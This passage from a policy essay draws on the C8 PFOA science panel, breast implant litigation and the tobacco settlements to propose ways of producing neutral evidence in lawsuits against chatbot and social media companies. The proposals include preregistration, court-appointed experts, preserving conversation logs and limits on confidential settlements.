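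By late 2012 the panel had found probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link for most of the diseases it considered. Other scientists could use the data too, and they published at least one result that a plaintiff's lawyer would probably not have paid for. *Inverse association of colorectal cancer prevalence to serum levels of perfluorooctane sulfonate*, by a team at West Virginia University, reported that people with more PFOA in their blood were less likely to have had colorectal cancer.

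About 3,500 people with one of the six conditions sued. DuPont could still argue that PFOA had not caused a particular person's cancer, but it lost the first trials. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled the claims for about $671 million.

The biggest drawback was that people who were ill in 2004 waited eight years to learn whether they could sue, and some died first. People with other diseases permanently lost their claims, even if later research supports them. The order of events still seems much better than in the implant cases. The researchers knew which question they had to answer, and neither side could seek another panel if it disliked the result.

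### Which safeguards would work for AI cases?

Conversation logs are the nearest substitute for the blood samples C8 used to measure exposure, so the first step in a similar study of a chatbot would be to make companies keep their logs and a copy of every model they retire. Researchers could then link the logs of consenting users to their hospital records. C8 took eight years, which is far too long for a product that changes every few months, but much of that time went on recruiting people and following their health. Companies already have their users' past conversations and hospitals have past diagnoses, so a two- or three-year study looks possible, though it would mostly assess models that nobody uses any more.

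Other safeguards cost less, and lawyers could adopt some of them tomorrow.

**Preregistration** means posting a dated plan that names the outcome and the analysis before the researchers see the data, so that readers can spot later changes. Otzipka and Volbert, for example, disclosed that they had planned on at least 206 participants and lowered the target when they couldn't recruit enough qualified people. Judges could give little weight to a study commissioned for a lawsuit unless the researchers had preregistered it, which would make it harder to hide studies that didn't produce the desired result. But preregistration wouldn't have stopped the tobacco companies from funding research on irrelevant questions, since scientists can preregister those studies too.

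The systematic reviews that Matias and Penney recommend can miss studies that a company never published, so reviewers should also search study registries for studies that began but have no published results.

**Disclosure of funding** is easy to require. Federal rules already make most paid experts reveal their fees, but not who funded the studies they cite. Disclosure warns the jury of a possible bias but doesn't remove it, and it can lead people to dismiss good work, as some did with the Mayo study.

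**Court-appointed experts** address partisanship more directly. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint them and lets either side cross-examine them. But in a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about one federal judge in five had ever appointed one. California judges have a similar power, and the coordinated suits against OpenAI would be a good place to use it, because one panel could serve dozens of cases.

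Timing would matter a great deal, because Pointer's panel had many studies to review, whereas a panel on chatbots and psychosis would now find none that compares users with similar non-users. It might correctly report that nobody has shown a link, and a judge might take that as proof that there isn't one. Neutral members would also be hard to find, because many researchers in the field depend on companies for money or access. CAT Lab notes that, unlike medical and environmental scientists, people who study digital technology have no well-established way to produce research that courts can use.

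**Sharing data** would let each side check the other's analysis. Chat logs reveal more about a person than cholesterol readings do, so researchers should probably analyze them on a secure system and take away only the results.

A study would be best protected from partisanship if a settlement paid for it and both sides agreed in advance what would follow from its findings. But the defendant has to be worried enough to sign such a settlement, and DuPont signed only after years of litigation.

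### What Meta has promised

Meta's settlement with the states was large enough to fund such a study many times over. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. The entire C8 settlement was less than 1 percent of that. But states may spend the money on many things, including after-school programs. In an interview in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), the law professor Matthew Lawrence compares this to the tobacco settlements, where some of the money paid for things like police gymnasiums.

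Meta has announced an independent research foundation, which would get data from users who consent. In *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack could not find the foundation among the settlement's obligations. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute told Hendrix that she didn't see a provision for it either. If they are right, Meta can decide how much data to share and when to stop. The teenagers who consent may also differ from those who don't, a problem that C8's $400 payments largely avoided.

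The independent auditor will see Meta's raw data, but mainly to check whether Meta has made the promised changes rather than whether teenagers sleep better. Cooper thinks the auditor's work plan could include measures of harm, since nothing in the settlement seems to forbid them. But the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, and Meta can leave anything it considers proprietary out of the public summaries, so independent scientists would have little to check.

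### Settlements that hide evidence

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and many settlements are secret, as in the Character.AI cases.

In 1984, Dow Corning lost a trial to Maria Stern, whose lawyers had found internal documents about the safety of the company's implants. The case later settled, but a court order kept the documents confidential, so regulators did not see much of this material until after the Hopkins verdict in 1991.

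A confidential settlement could have kept the evidence about C8 from the public. The first people to sue were a farming family who had lost almost 300 cattle near a DuPont landfill, and according to Frisbee and colleagues, they settled confidentially in 2001. By then their lawyer, Robert Bilott, had sent federal regulators a long letter with many of DuPont's documents. The class action began that August. If Bilott had waited until after the settlement to send the letter, the neighbors might not have learned what was in their water for years.

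Confidentiality has good reasons behind it. Chat logs can contain a dead teenager's most private writing, and a company may pay more for a confidential settlement. A family who needs the money shouldn't have to give it up for the sake of research. Florida tried to limit the practice in 1990 with a law against court orders and agreements that conceal a "public hazard." To use the law, someone has to persuade a judge that the product has caused injury and is likely to do so again, which is usually what the two sides disputed in the lawsuit.

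The tobacco settlements of 1998 are a better model because they required the companies to open millions of internal documents to the public. Those documents are why historians can describe the lawyers' special projects in detail. A settlement with a chatbot company could keep the payment and the family's name secret, but require the company to preserve the model and give its safety tests to independent researchers.
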